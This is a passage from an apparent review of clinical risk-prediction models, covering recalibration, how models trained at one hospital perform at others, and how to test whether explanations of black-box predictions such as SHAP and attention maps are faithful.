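For the fifth step, researchers fit a small logistic regression to the new hospital's patients, with the model's predicted risk *q* as its only input:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × log(*q* / (1 − *q*))

Here *p* is the risk that matches the observed outcomes, *a* is the calibration intercept and *b* is the calibration slope. If the predictions are right, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. Suppose the new hospital's data give an intercept of −0.6 and a slope of 0.8. The formula then corrects three patients' risks as follows:

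| Predicted risk | Log-odds | Corrected log-odds | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.94 | −2.96 | 5% |
| 30% | −0.85 | −1.28 | 22% |
| 60% | 0.41 | −0.28 | 43% |

The low prediction was about right and the high ones were too high. Many papers report the intercept from a separate fit in which *b* is fixed at 1. That intercept is negative when the predictions are too high on average and positive when they are too low.

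Replacing the original risks with these corrected ones is called recalibration. It requires only two numbers from local data and doesn't change the AUROC. The hospital should estimate these numbers on one group of patients and check them on another.

If the model ranks patients poorly, recalibration can't help, and the hospital needs to retrain the model on its own records. Dam and colleagues cite an earlier test in which retraining raised a model's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.79. Because retraining produces a new model, the hospital then needs to test it on later patients.

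A hospital should reject a model that does no better than a score it could calculate by hand, such as LACE or HOSPITAL. The fairest way to compare the two is to test both on the new hospital's own patients.

### Six models moved between Dresden and Boston

*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether simple models generalize better to other hospitals. The researchers used intensive care records of 25,062 patients at a university hospital in Dresden, Germany, and 94,458 records from MIMIC-IV. They trained each model at one hospital and tested it at both, then swapped the hospitals.

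The six models were a logistic regression, a decision tree, two kinds of GAM (one an EBM), boosted trees and a neural network. All used the same 28 inputs, such as age, heart rate and blood tests. The researchers left out drugs, reasons for admission and treatment choices because these vary more between hospitals. A model that relied on them would probably have lost more accuracy at another hospital.

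The models predicted death in intensive care, a stay there of at least seven days, and a return to intensive care within 72 hours of leaving. The paper defines readmission as this return, so its readmission results may not apply to patients who have gone home. In the table, the loss is the model's AUROC at the hospital where it was trained minus its AUROC at the other hospital.

| | Death | Long stay | Return within 72 hours |
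|---|---|---|---|
| Best AUROC at home, Dresden | 0.897 (boosted trees) | 0.737 (EBM) | 0.642 (EBM) |
| Best AUROC at home, Boston | 0.885 (boosted trees) | 0.784 (boosted trees) | 0.646 (boosted trees) |
| Smallest loss, Dresden to Boston | 0.065 (regression) | 0.008 (regression) | 0.012 (decision tree) |
| Largest loss, Dresden to Boston | 0.115 (neural network) | 0.089 (neural network) | 0.096 (neural network) |
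| Smallest loss, Boston to Dresden | 0.061 (regression) | 0.150 (regression) | 0.043 (regression) |
| Largest loss, Boston to Dresden | 0.102 (neural network) | 0.201 (boosted trees) | 0.092 (boosted trees) |
| Best AUROC after the move | EBM, both directions | Regression, both directions | EBM in one direction, regression in the other |

For predicting deaths, regression lost the least accuracy at the new hospital, but the EBM had the highest AUROC there, whichever hospital the models were trained at. At the hospital where the models were trained, choosing the EBM over boosted trees would have lowered AUROC by less than 0.01 in either case. Neither boosted trees nor the neural network was the best model in any test at a new hospital.

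Predictions of a long stay transferred badly from Boston to Dresden. The boosted trees fell to an AUROC of about 0.58, while a model trained in Dresden reached 0.737. The researchers suggest that hospital policy and clinical judgement affect the length of a stay more than they affect death. Differences between the patients also explain part of the drop, since even Dresden's own models predicted long stays less well than Boston's models did in Boston.

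Bohlen and colleagues describe readmission as the outcome that transferred most consistently. The drops in score were small, but the scores were low to begin with. Boston's boosted trees fell from 0.646 to about 0.55 in Dresden, losing nearly two-thirds of their advantage over guessing.

The paper's statistical tests favour the simpler models, but they are less convincing than they look because they treat 25 evaluations of each model as separate results, although these reuse the same patients from the same two hospitals. More such evaluations can't show how the models would perform at a third hospital. The researchers also measured only AUROC, so the study doesn't show whether any model's predicted risks were accurate at the other hospital.

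### How much local data is enough

Bohlen and colleagues also tested when a hospital no longer needs outside data. They trained models on between 250 and 16,000 Dresden patients, with and without 55,832 patients from Boston. For predicting death, the Boston data stopped helping once the training set included about 500 Dresden patients for regression, 1,250 for the EBM and 4,250 for boosted trees. The results for the other two outcomes were similar.

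These figures depend on how common the outcome is. About 5.7% of the Dresden patients died, so 500 patients would include about 29 deaths, 1,250 would include 71, and 4,250 would include 242. A regression with 28 inputs fitted to 29 deaths would have unstable weights. Adding Boston's patients no longer improved the regression once it had 500 Dresden patients, but that doesn't show that the local regression was good enough to use.

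Mixing in the Boston data this way may also have put regression at a disadvantage. Regression fits a single set of weights, which would mostly describe Boston when 55,832 patients came from there and 500 from Dresden. Boosted trees can learn different patterns for different kinds of patients, so they can use the extra data with less harm. A hospital could instead recalibrate an outside model on its 500 patients, but this experiment did not test that.

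### The oxygen setting that meant different things

The curves from the EBMs showed one reason the models lost accuracy. In the Boston model, a lower concentration of inspired oxygen was associated with a higher risk of death. In the Dresden model, it was associated with a lower risk, which a doctor would expect because sicker patients usually need more oxygen.

The researchers think the hospitals recorded oxygen differently. Room air is 21% oxygen, and Dresden seems to have entered that figure for patients who weren't on a ventilator. The value was missing for 46% of patients in Boston and 1% in Dresden, and the average recorded value was 55% in Boston and 31% in Dresden. The Boston model had therefore learned mainly from patients receiving extra oxygen. In Dresden, it would have raised the predicted risk of patients breathing room air.

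There was a similar problem with albumin, a blood protein. Higher albumin lowered the predicted risk in Boston, which agrees with medical research, but raised it in Dresden. Comparing averages would have missed this because albumin values were much alike at the two hospitals. Other curves matched well. For example, both EBMs predicted the lowest risk at a heart rate of 70 to 80 beats per minute.

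A hospital can inspect an EBM's curves without seeing the training data, which helps if the seller can't share patient records. It can then remove the oxygen curve or change how it records oxygen before using the model. The researchers also found the reversal by running SHAP on boosted trees, so finding it didn't require a readable model.

All the models the researchers examined, including regression, had learned the same reversed patterns for oxygen and albumin, so those patterns don't explain why the complex models lost more accuracy. Bohlen and colleagues conclude that the complex models must also have relied on subtler local patterns that the plots did not show.

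Extending these findings to discharge notes is an inference. A transformer has millions of weights that can learn one hospital's habits, but pretraining on text from many sources might make it less dependent on them. This study did not test which effect is stronger.

### Three Dutch hospitals and the wrong risks for heart surgery

Dam and colleagues tested Pacmed Critical, a commercial model that Dutch hospitals use to help decide when a patient can leave intensive care. It uses boosted trees to predict death or a return to intensive care within seven days. The study covered 44,837 patients at Amsterdam University Medical Center (Amsterdam UMC) and two large teaching hospitals, OLVG and Maasstad. The researchers trained one model on each hospital's data and a fourth on the combined data from OLVG and Maasstad.

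| Trained at | AUROC at Maasstad | AUROC at OLVG | AUROC at Amsterdam UMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 0.709 | 0.689 | 0.697 |
| OLVG | 0.705 | 0.740 | 0.705 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 0.692 | 0.710 | 0.765 |
| OLVG and Maasstad combined | 0.709 | 0.740 | 0.711 |

The losses ranged from almost nothing to 0.068. Combining data from two hospitals barely helped at the third, where the AUROC was 0.711, compared with 0.705 for the better of the models trained on one hospital's data.

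The outside models scored lower than Amsterdam UMC's own model mostly because of patients who had had heart surgery. These patients made up about half of the total at OLVG and Amsterdam UMC, while Maasstad doesn't perform heart surgery. Among the other patients, the outside models scored only 0.012 to 0.021 lower than Amsterdam UMC's own model.

The OLVG model ranked Amsterdam's heart surgery patients almost as well as the local model did (AUROC 0.756 against 0.773), but it gave them an average risk of 8.5% when only 2.2% had the outcome. This overestimate also lowered the overall AUROC, because the model ranked many of these patients above others who were at higher risk. The researchers suggest that differences in surgical technique and strict local rules for leaving intensive care might explain it.

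Recalibrating the whole model at once would not have fixed this. Across all Amsterdam patients, the OLVG model predicted an average risk of 10.0% and the observed rate was 5.9%. Bringing the average down to 5.9% means multiplying the odds by about 0.56, an intercept of roughly −0.57. Applied to the average risk in each group, that correction gives approximately these results:

| Amsterdam patients | Predicted risk | Observed rate | Risk after one correction for everyone |
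|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | 8.5% | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| All others | 11.3% | 9.2% | 6.7% |

The heart surgery patients' predicted risk would still be more than twice the observed rate, and the other patients' predicted risk would go from too high to too low. The hospital would have to correct each group separately, so calibration checks need to cover the main groups of patients as well as all patients together.

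Amsterdam's own model also depended on local testing practice. Its most influential input was whether doctors had measured the heart enzyme, probably because they ordered the test mainly for certain patients. At a hospital that orders the test for everyone, or for no one, this input would be the same for every patient and could not help distinguish between them.

### Small regressions at 47 children's hospitals

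Transparent models can give wrong risks too. *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* (Carroll, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested three logistic regressions from one US children's hospital, each with four to seven inputs. The researchers fixed the weights using data from 2016 to 2018, then applied them to 2019 discharges from the same hospital and 835,169 discharges from 47 others. The outcome was any return to the same hospital within 30 days, planned or unplanned.

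| Patients | AUROC at home, 2016–2018 | AUROC at home, 2019 | Median AUROC at 47 other hospitals (range) | Hospitals with adequate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hospital stay in the past six months | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.64 (0.60–0.68) | 9 of 47 |
| At least one stay in the past six months | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.73 (0.64–0.80) | 3 of 47 |
| Infants under six months | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.65 (0.53–0.74) | 9 of 47 |

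The models ranked patients about as well at a typical other hospital as they did in the same year at the hospital where they were developed. Most of the drop in performance had already appeared among later patients at the original hospital. Carroll and colleagues mention changes in circulating viruses and the small number of inputs as possible causes, but a fall of 0.11 or 0.12 within a year is very large for such simple models.

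The earlier scores may have been too high. The regressions included a separate adjustment for each patient, known as a random effect, which reflects whether that patient had returned. If the researchers used those adjustments to calculate the 2016–2018 scores, the models had an advantage they would lose with new patients.

Performance also varied widely between hospitals, which the median does not show. For children with a recent stay, an AUROC of 0.80 would be useful almost anywhere, but 0.64 is little better than many points-based scores achieve. The model did best at hospitals with more patients who had used hospital care many times before.

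Few hospitals passed the calibration test, which required an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. With thousands of discharges per hospital, the test can detect errors too small to matter. But at one hospital, the model for children with a recent stay clearly underestimated the risk across the whole range, and at another it clearly overestimated the higher risks. Because the errors differed, each hospital would need its own correction.

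### Moving models that use notes

There is less evidence on notes, and most of it comes from sister hospitals or from models that researchers retrained at each site. For example, the psychiatric study in the previous section covered four hospitals but didn't test a model trained at one hospital at another.

NYUTron is the best-known early example. In 2023, its developers reported two tests, both within NYU's health system. In one, they fine-tuned the model on discharge notes from either a Manhattan hospital or a Brooklyn one, then tested each version at both. The version fine-tuned at the test hospital always did better, whichever notes they had used for pretraining. In the other, they ran the model on 29,286 new discharges across NYU's hospitals in early 2022, and its AUROC was 0.787.

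A later study of the same system shows that an overall figure can hide a lot of variation. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (2024), Rahman, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with NYUTron's pretrained weights to predict 30-day readmission from notes written on admission. All four hospitals contributed training notes, and the researchers tested the model on new patients from the following six months. They then fine-tuned a separate version for each hospital. They measured calibration as the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

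| Hospital | Training notes | AUROC, shared model | AUROC, local model | Calibration gap, shared model | Calibration gap, local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The shared model's overall AUROC was 0.736, but at the smallest hospital the model was no better than guessing. About 14% of patients there returned, and the model's predicted risks were wrong by about 42 percentage points on average. Local fine-tuning helped, though not enough to make the model useful. The paper gives no margins of error for individual hospitals, and the smallest one may have had few test patients.

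The model had seemed to work at the same hospital when tested on randomly chosen notes, with an AUROC of 0.709. That test could include patients whose other notes were in the training data, while the later test used only new patients. Adding similar notes from other hospitals raised the AUROC on the random test to 0.748 but lowered it on later patients to 0.500. A buyer who saw only the random test would have misjudged both versions.

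### The same method at two emergency departments

*A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with conventional ones at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York and at Vanderbilt. The models predicted whether a patient sent home from the emergency department would return and be admitted within nine days, which happened after about 1% of visits.

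A language model used the notes and structured data to summarize how ill each patient was. It then predicted the outcome from that summary and the structured data. In some tests, it also received a few similar past cases as examples. The researchers fitted the conventional models separately at each site, and local rules required them to use different commercial language models at the two sites. The study therefore tested the same method at both sites rather than testing a model built at one site on patients from the other.

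| Model | AUROC, Weill Cornell | AUROC, Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Best commercial language model | 0.746 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.789 (GPT-5 mini) |
| Qwen3-8B, an open language model | 0.713 | 0.730 |
| Logistic regression, structured data | 0.691 | 0.799 |
| Boosted trees, structured data | 0.723 | 0.720 |

At Weill Cornell, the commercial language model scored 0.055 higher than regression and 0.023 higher than boosted trees. At Vanderbilt, regression scored slightly higher than the language model. Liu and colleagues suggest that Vanderbilt's structured data already captured most of what the notes could add. But only 106 patients in the Vanderbilt sample returned and were admitted, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between the models there.

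A hospital choosing a model should first fit a regression to its own structured data, since another hospital's results may not show which type will do better there. Regression took about a millisecond per patient, while the Gemini version took more than a second and processed about 17,600 tokens with three examples per outcome. About 24% of Gemini's summaries contained at least one clinical fact that the researchers' automatic check could not find in the record. The study did not test calibration.

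### A text regression that did move

One regression that uses notes has transferred well between hospitals, but on an easier task. In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025) built models to identify whether a note confirms that the patient has heart failure, using 2,800 notes from Massachusetts General Hospital and Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data. The regression used word and phrase counts from the notes, together with diagnosis codes and drugs.

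The model for congestive heart failure (CHF) had an AUROC of 0.968 when trained at Beth Israel and tested at Massachusetts General, and 0.927 when the hospitals were swapped. These scores are far higher than any for readmission because the diagnosis is usually written in the note, often as "CHF". A model for readmission has to use indirect clues, which may differ more between hospitals.

The researchers also tried RoBERTa, a general-purpose transformer, but only on the two hospitals' combined data, where it reached 0.866. They used its representation of the text without fine-tuning the model. The study doesn't show how well a fine-tuned transformer would have done, or whether any transformer trained at one hospital would have performed well at the other.

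### Why notes may travel badly

Some of the readable weights in the heart failure regression depend on the layout of a form. The model gives "CHF" after empty square brackets a weight of −0.54, which lowers the predicted probability, and "congestive heart failure" after empty round brackets +0.52, which raises it. Both patterns probably come from medical history questionnaires. A hospital that prints its questionnaire differently could get wrong predictions for patients with the same history.

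Standard text can also mislead a model directly. Some false positives came from printed instructions for patients to mention heart failure to their doctor. A transformer can learn the same kind of shortcut, but nobody could find it by reading a list of weights.

The meaning of an abbreviation can depend on the hospital and department. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, so a model trained where it nearly always means one of these may misread it elsewhere. Differences in templates also affect models that use only the start of a note, because one hospital's notes may open with the patient's history and another's with two pages of laboratory results.

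Bohlen and colleagues could convert Dresden's blood glucose values to Boston's units with simple arithmetic, but a model trained on English notes can't be expected to work on German ones without translation or retraining. Even within the United States, MIMIC's notes differ from a working hospital's notes because underscores replace names and dates.

Rahman and colleagues measured how well their pretrained model could predict hidden words in each hospital's notes. The results were nearly the same at all four hospitals, including the one where readmission predictions failed. The failure there was therefore more likely due to the hospital's small number of training notes or its different patients than to unfamiliar wording.

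### Changes over time

There is some evidence that the performance of pretrained models declines less over time than that of simple ones. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) pretrained a transformer to predict the next day's codes from earlier ones in Stanford patients' records. They then froze the transformer and fitted a logistic regression to its output for each of four outcomes. For comparison, they fitted regressions to counts of the codes. They trained both kinds of model on admissions from 2009 to 2012 and tested them on patients up to 2021.

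For the outcomes where accuracy clearly declined, the pretrained model's AUROC fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% for ordinary regression. For admission to intensive care, for example, it fell by 3.3% with the pretrained model and 8.0% with regression. The researchers suggest that pretraining captures relationships between codes, and that these relationships change less over time than the link between any single code and an outcome.

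For 30-day readmission, the result was reversed, with the pretrained model losing 7.3% and ordinary regression losing 4.4%. Readmission was also the only one of the four outcomes for which the pretrained model didn't rank patients better overall. Calibration results were mixed. The study favours regression for readmission, but it is at most indirect evidence about discharge notes because the model used codes rather than text.

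Any model needs regular checks after a hospital starts using it. NYUTron's accuracy varied from month to month, and the small paediatric regressions scored much lower in 2019 than in earlier years. Checking the AUROC, intercept and slope on recent patients would show when to recalibrate or retrain.

### The missing comparison

A limited search found no study that tested a finished transformer for discharge notes at an unrelated hospital alongside a transparent model. NYUTron's developers compared how changing the training site affected their model and boosted trees using the LACE inputs, but boosted trees aren't transparent, and the comparison was within NYU's own system.

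A suitable study would freeze three models built at one hospital: a transformer that uses discharge notes, a GAM with a few dozen structured inputs, and a regression that uses both structured data and readable features from the notes. It would then test them on the same patients at several unrelated hospitals and report the differences in AUROC and each model's calibration before and after local correction. Until someone does this, any claim that a discharge-note transformer or a transparent model will still perform better at a new hospital rests on evidence from other kinds of data or other outcomes.

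## Testing the explanations given for black-box predictions

A post-hoc explanation can reveal a real fault. When Bohlen and colleagues compared Dresden with Boston, running SHAP on boosted trees exposed the reversed oxygen pattern. A hospital that prefers a transformer could show an explanation beside each prediction, but this can substitute for a transparent model only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually used. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to a clinician, without being faithful.

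### What the explanations measure

Software often displays a transformer's attention weights as a heat map over the note. The weights don't show whether a word raised or lowered the predicted risk, so the darkest words aren't necessarily the reasons for the prediction.

SHAP measures how much the prediction changes when the model receives an input, averaged over every order in which the inputs could arrive. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, give the formula, which in simpler notation is:

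contribution of *i* = Σ_S [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ f(S and *i*) − f(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that doesn't include *i*, |S| is the size of that group, and f(S) is the prediction from the inputs in S alone. With two inputs, both fractions equal one half. Suppose a model gives these risks for the invented patient:

| Facts the model receives | Predicted risk |
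|---|---|
| Neither | 15% |
| Missed dialysis | 25% |
| Lives alone | 17% |
| Both | 35% |

Missed dialysis raises the prediction by 10 percentage points if it is added first and by 18 if it is added after "lives alone", so its SHAP value is the average, 14. Living alone adds 2 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, for an average of 6. The two values add up to the full rise from 15% to 35%.

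A second model that always adds 14 points for missed dialysis and 6 for living alone would give this patient the same risk and the same SHAP values. But for someone who missed dialysis and lives with family, the original model predicts 25%, while the second would predict 29%. One patient's SHAP values therefore don't show what the model would predict for someone else, or for the same patient if her daughter moved in.

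Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the average from a sample. It must also replace each missing input with something, such as a blank or a typical value, which can produce a record unlike any real patient's.

A language model's written reasons are the easiest explanations to read, but they aren't a record of how it reached its answer.

### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

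Rudin (2018; journal version 2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations can't make up for a model nobody can read. The usual explanation is a simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, the hospital could use it and discard the black box, so if the hospital still needs the black box, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and a clinician can't tell which patients those are. Rudin concludes that the clinician can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the black box either.

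An explanation can match a black-box model's predictions while using different inputs, so matching them isn't enough to show that the explanation is correct. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that included race and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. Similarly, an explanation of a readmission model might be based on a patient's insurance when the model used her earlier admissions.

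Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows attention maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog. The maps look almost the same because they show which part of the picture affected the network's output, but not how.

Her other main premise is that black boxes are rarely much more accurate than transparent models when the data are structured and the inputs have clear meanings. She worked on a project to predict electrical failures in New York, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

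Rudin considers a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) expects such a rule to keep almost all black boxes out of these decisions. Rudin also suggests a weaker rule, under which anyone introducing a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital can ask a vendor for that comparison without waiting for a law. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* agrees with Rudin on readmission, and attributes the popularity of explained black boxes partly to the money already invested in them.

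Any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, but those errors don't necessarily matter. Clinicians rely on many tests that are wrong more than 10% of the time, because they know roughly how often the tests are wrong and in which patients. That information is usually missing for explanations.

The accuracy premise fits the earlier results on structured data, where a GAM with pairs came within 0.001 AUROC of boosted trees. But that GAM had 4,456 terms, which supports an objection in *No silver bullet* that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that such models need explaining too.

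### Is text an exception?

Rudin's premise about accuracy applies to inputs with clear meanings, which single words in a note often lack. In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) predicted death in hospital from the parts of MIMIC-III notes that describe a patient's admission. BigBird, a transformer that accepts long texts, reached an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.811 for logistic regression on word counts and 0.765 for an EBM. CORELS, which finds short lists of rules and is one of Rudin's main examples, couldn't handle so many words.

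*Explaining care need assessment surveys* (Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap. The study used 72,680 applications for long-term care in the Berlin region to predict the level of need that assessors had recorded. It measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| Model | Average F1, three levels of need | Average F1, all levels |
|---|---|---|
| Word and phrase counts | 0.761 | 0.589 |
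| BERT, whole text | 0.808 | 0.654 |
| BERT, first 512 tokens | – | 0.501 |

Given the whole text, BERT did better on every task. But the assessors wrote their notes to justify the level, so these tasks are closer to recognizing a decision than to predicting a readmission.

These results make text a partial exception. Transformers have an advantage, though often a small one, and the most readable models do badly on raw words. A word-count regression has too many weights to read in full, but a clinician can explain any one prediction exactly by listing each word in the note with the amount it added or subtracted, which isn't possible with a transformer. Another possible route is to use a few meaningful features, as the most accurate models did in Rudin's New York project, where the data included free-text repair tickets. For discharge notes, the features researchers have tried so far lose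 some accuracy.

### Validation instead of explanation

Unlike Rudin, other critics of explanations would accept a black box that has passed enough tests. *To explain or not to explain?* sets out the argument that clinicians need a system to be accurate and validated more than they need it to explain its outputs. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and her colleagues also put validation ahead of explanation in 2021. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she worries that explanations do harm by making people trust AI more even when it is less accurate.

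Validation is essential, but it can't find every fault. The pneumonia model's asthma pattern was real, so it would have improved the model's score in a test at another hospital that sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Someone had to see the pattern and know why it was dangerous. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept some of the doubts about explanation methods but still defend their use in medicine. Researchers can test whether a particular method is good enough.

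### Deleting the highlighted words

If an explanation correctly identifies the words behind a prediction, deleting those words should change the prediction. Suppose a model gives the invented patient a 40% risk and the explanation highlights "missed dialysis sessions" and "declined". Deleting those words lowers the predicted risk to 22%, while deleting the same number of random words lowers it only to 38%. Keeping only the highlighted words gives a predicted risk of 37%, close to the original.

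Researchers call the 18-point drop comprehensiveness and the 3-point drop sufficiency. For a good explanation, the first should be large and the second small. The random deletions are needed for comparison because any deletion can make the text read unnaturally, and a model may react to that instead of to the loss of particular words. Deleting a "no" can also reverse a sentence's meaning.

Fan and colleagues ran these tests on models that used diagnosis codes and laboratory results recorded over time in MIMIC-IV. They trained three neural networks for each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and a diabetic emergency. They scored six explanation methods on about 1,000 samples per task by multiplying comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency. The table shows how often each method beat random highlighting.

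| Method | How it works | Beat random highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | Weights attention by how strongly the prediction responds to it | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up the prediction's response as inputs move from blank to their real values | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | Averages the effect of adding each input | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | Traces the response back through the network, with corrections for attention | 7 of 9 |
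| DeepLIFT | Traces differences from a blank input back through the network | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | Fits a small regression to predictions for altered copies of the record | 6 of 9 |

Gradient-weighted attention did best overall, beating integrated gradients in four of six comparisons and running about 15 times faster. It works only on networks with attention, which is why the study reports six results for it. The study didn't test ordinary attention weights, so it doesn't support using a plain heat map of them.

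The researchers advise against SHAP and LIME because they were slower and less faithful than the best methods. Explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. Those times would seriously hinder an audit of a whole hospital's predictions, but a team planning one discharge could easily wait the eight seconds or so that SHAP takes per patient. The researchers also warn that their findings may not apply to notes.

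### Explanations that look right

Şerbetci and colleagues tested explanations of text and found that the ones that looked best weren't always faithful. They ranked phrases by importance across the whole dataset, deleted the top ones from 500 test documents and measured how much the predictions changed. One researcher also judged whether the top 20 phrases for each of seven tasks were relevant to that task.

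The human judge accepted 87% of the phrases from integrated gradients, the highest share for any method, when the ranking favoured phrases specific to one task. But this integrated gradients ranking did about as well as a random one in the deletion test. The judge accepted 86% of the phrases from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction score back through the network layer by layer. This method did better in the deletion test and was clearly the best at explaining individual predictions.

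The judge accepted at most 75% of the phrases from the word-count model. Those phrases came directly from the model's weights, so they describe what it used even when they look irrelevant. A clinician choosing the explanations that looked most relevant would have preferred the black box's. One person's judgement of 140 phrases per method is too little evidence to establish small differences, but it shows why plausibility needs a separate test.

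Developers often offer an explanation's plausibility as evidence for it. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) applies integrated gradients to a transformer built from a database of 75 million patients and reports that the explanations agree with known risk factors. A method that highlighted well-known risk factors in every record would also pass that check. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) makes the general point that a persuasive explanation may be little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

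### Changing one detail about the patient

A hospital can also test a model without any explanation, by editing a note and running the model again. For the invented note, a tester might try these changes:

| Edit | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| "Lives alone" becomes "Lives with her daughter" | The risk falls or stays the same |
| "Team advised" becomes "The team recommended" | No change |
| Add "aged 68", then change it to "aged 69" | Almost no change |
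| "Within one week" becomes "within six weeks" | The risk rises or stays the same |

Editing a note and rerunning the model partly answers another of Rudin's objections, that clinicians can't combine a black box's score with information missing from the record. If the team knows that a patient's daughter is moving in, they can add this to the note and see the new predicted risk, although the model may not adjust it correctly.

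The best-known test of this kind is by van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*. They copied 9,829 MIMIC-III admission notes, changing only the patient's stated age, gender or ethnicity. They compared the average risk of death in hospital predicted by three BERT-type models, which had the same design and fine-tuning data but different pretraining.

| | PubMedBERT | CORe | BioBERT |
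|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the original notes | 0.843 | 0.840 | 0.826 |
| Risk if every patient is female | 33.5% | 23.9% | 11.9% |
| Risk if every patient is male | 33.3% | 24.5% | 12.1% |
| Risk if every patient is transgender | 32.6% | 22.9% | 11.7% |
| Risk with no ethnicity mentioned | 33.3% | 24.3% | 12.0% |
| Risk if every patient is African American | 32.9% | 23.9% | 11.6% |
| Effect of age | Small rise after 60, steeper after 90 | Follows the training data closely | Almost none until after 90 |

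The models have similar AUROCs but behave very differently. BioBERT would predict much the same risk of death for a 48-year-old as for an 88-year-old, which doctors would not accept. All three models predicted a lower risk for patients described as transgender. The training data included only seven transgender patients, most of them probably young, so an older transgender patient could get too low a score. The average predicted risk for the same patients also ranges from 12% to 33% across the models, so at least two of them must be badly calibrated.

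The shifts for gender and ethnicity are mostly below one percentage point, though an average can hide larger changes for individuals. The models' diagnosis predictions were more concerning. PubMedBERT, the most accurate model, was the most sensitive to gender and ethnicity, and CORe gave lower probabilities for many diagnoses when a note described the patient as African American. The models also gave a higher risk of heart rhythm problems at 73 than at 74, which suggests that they process ages as separate words instead of numbers.

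The same approach works on language models that a hospital can access only through a vendor. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, invented 20,000 patients, had three older language models estimate their kidney function, and fitted a regression to the estimates. GPT-4's estimates were 15% higher for Black patients than for otherwise identical patients, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 23% higher and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 1% higher. An estimate that is too high can hide kidney disease, and specialists have abandoned an equation that added 16% for Black patients because the adjustment has no scientific basis.

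In another experiment, Han and colleagues fitted a regression with 20 inputs to GPT-4's estimates of heart disease risk. Among 357,113 people in the UK, it ranked patients slightly better than a standard risk calculator, with a concordance index (a version of AUROC for events over time) of 0.736 against 0.726. This illustrates Rudin's point that a good enough imitation could replace the black box. But the inputs were structured data, and a regression like this would miss anything that appears only in a note.

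### Repeating the explanation

An explanation should stay much the same if a tester generates it again or changes a few words in the note without changing the meaning. SHAP and LIME both rely on random samples, so two runs on the same note can give different explanations. Language models can also vary between runs, and Han and colleagues found that one gave inconsistent answers when asked repeatedly about the same patient.

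Naylor and colleagues tested how stable the explanations were on 35 notes. They made 15 copies of each note, replaced about 10% of the words in each copy with similar ones, and recorded the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the text. BigBird scored 21.5 with integrated gradients and 32.8 with a simpler gradient method, while logistic regression scored 0.4 with SHAP. The two models represent text differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but BigBird's explanations appear far less stable.

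A stable explanation can still be wrong. For example, one that highlighted the same words in every note would be perfectly stable but useless. The regression's true explanation, taken directly from its weights, scored 1.8, which is less stable than SHAP's approximation of it.

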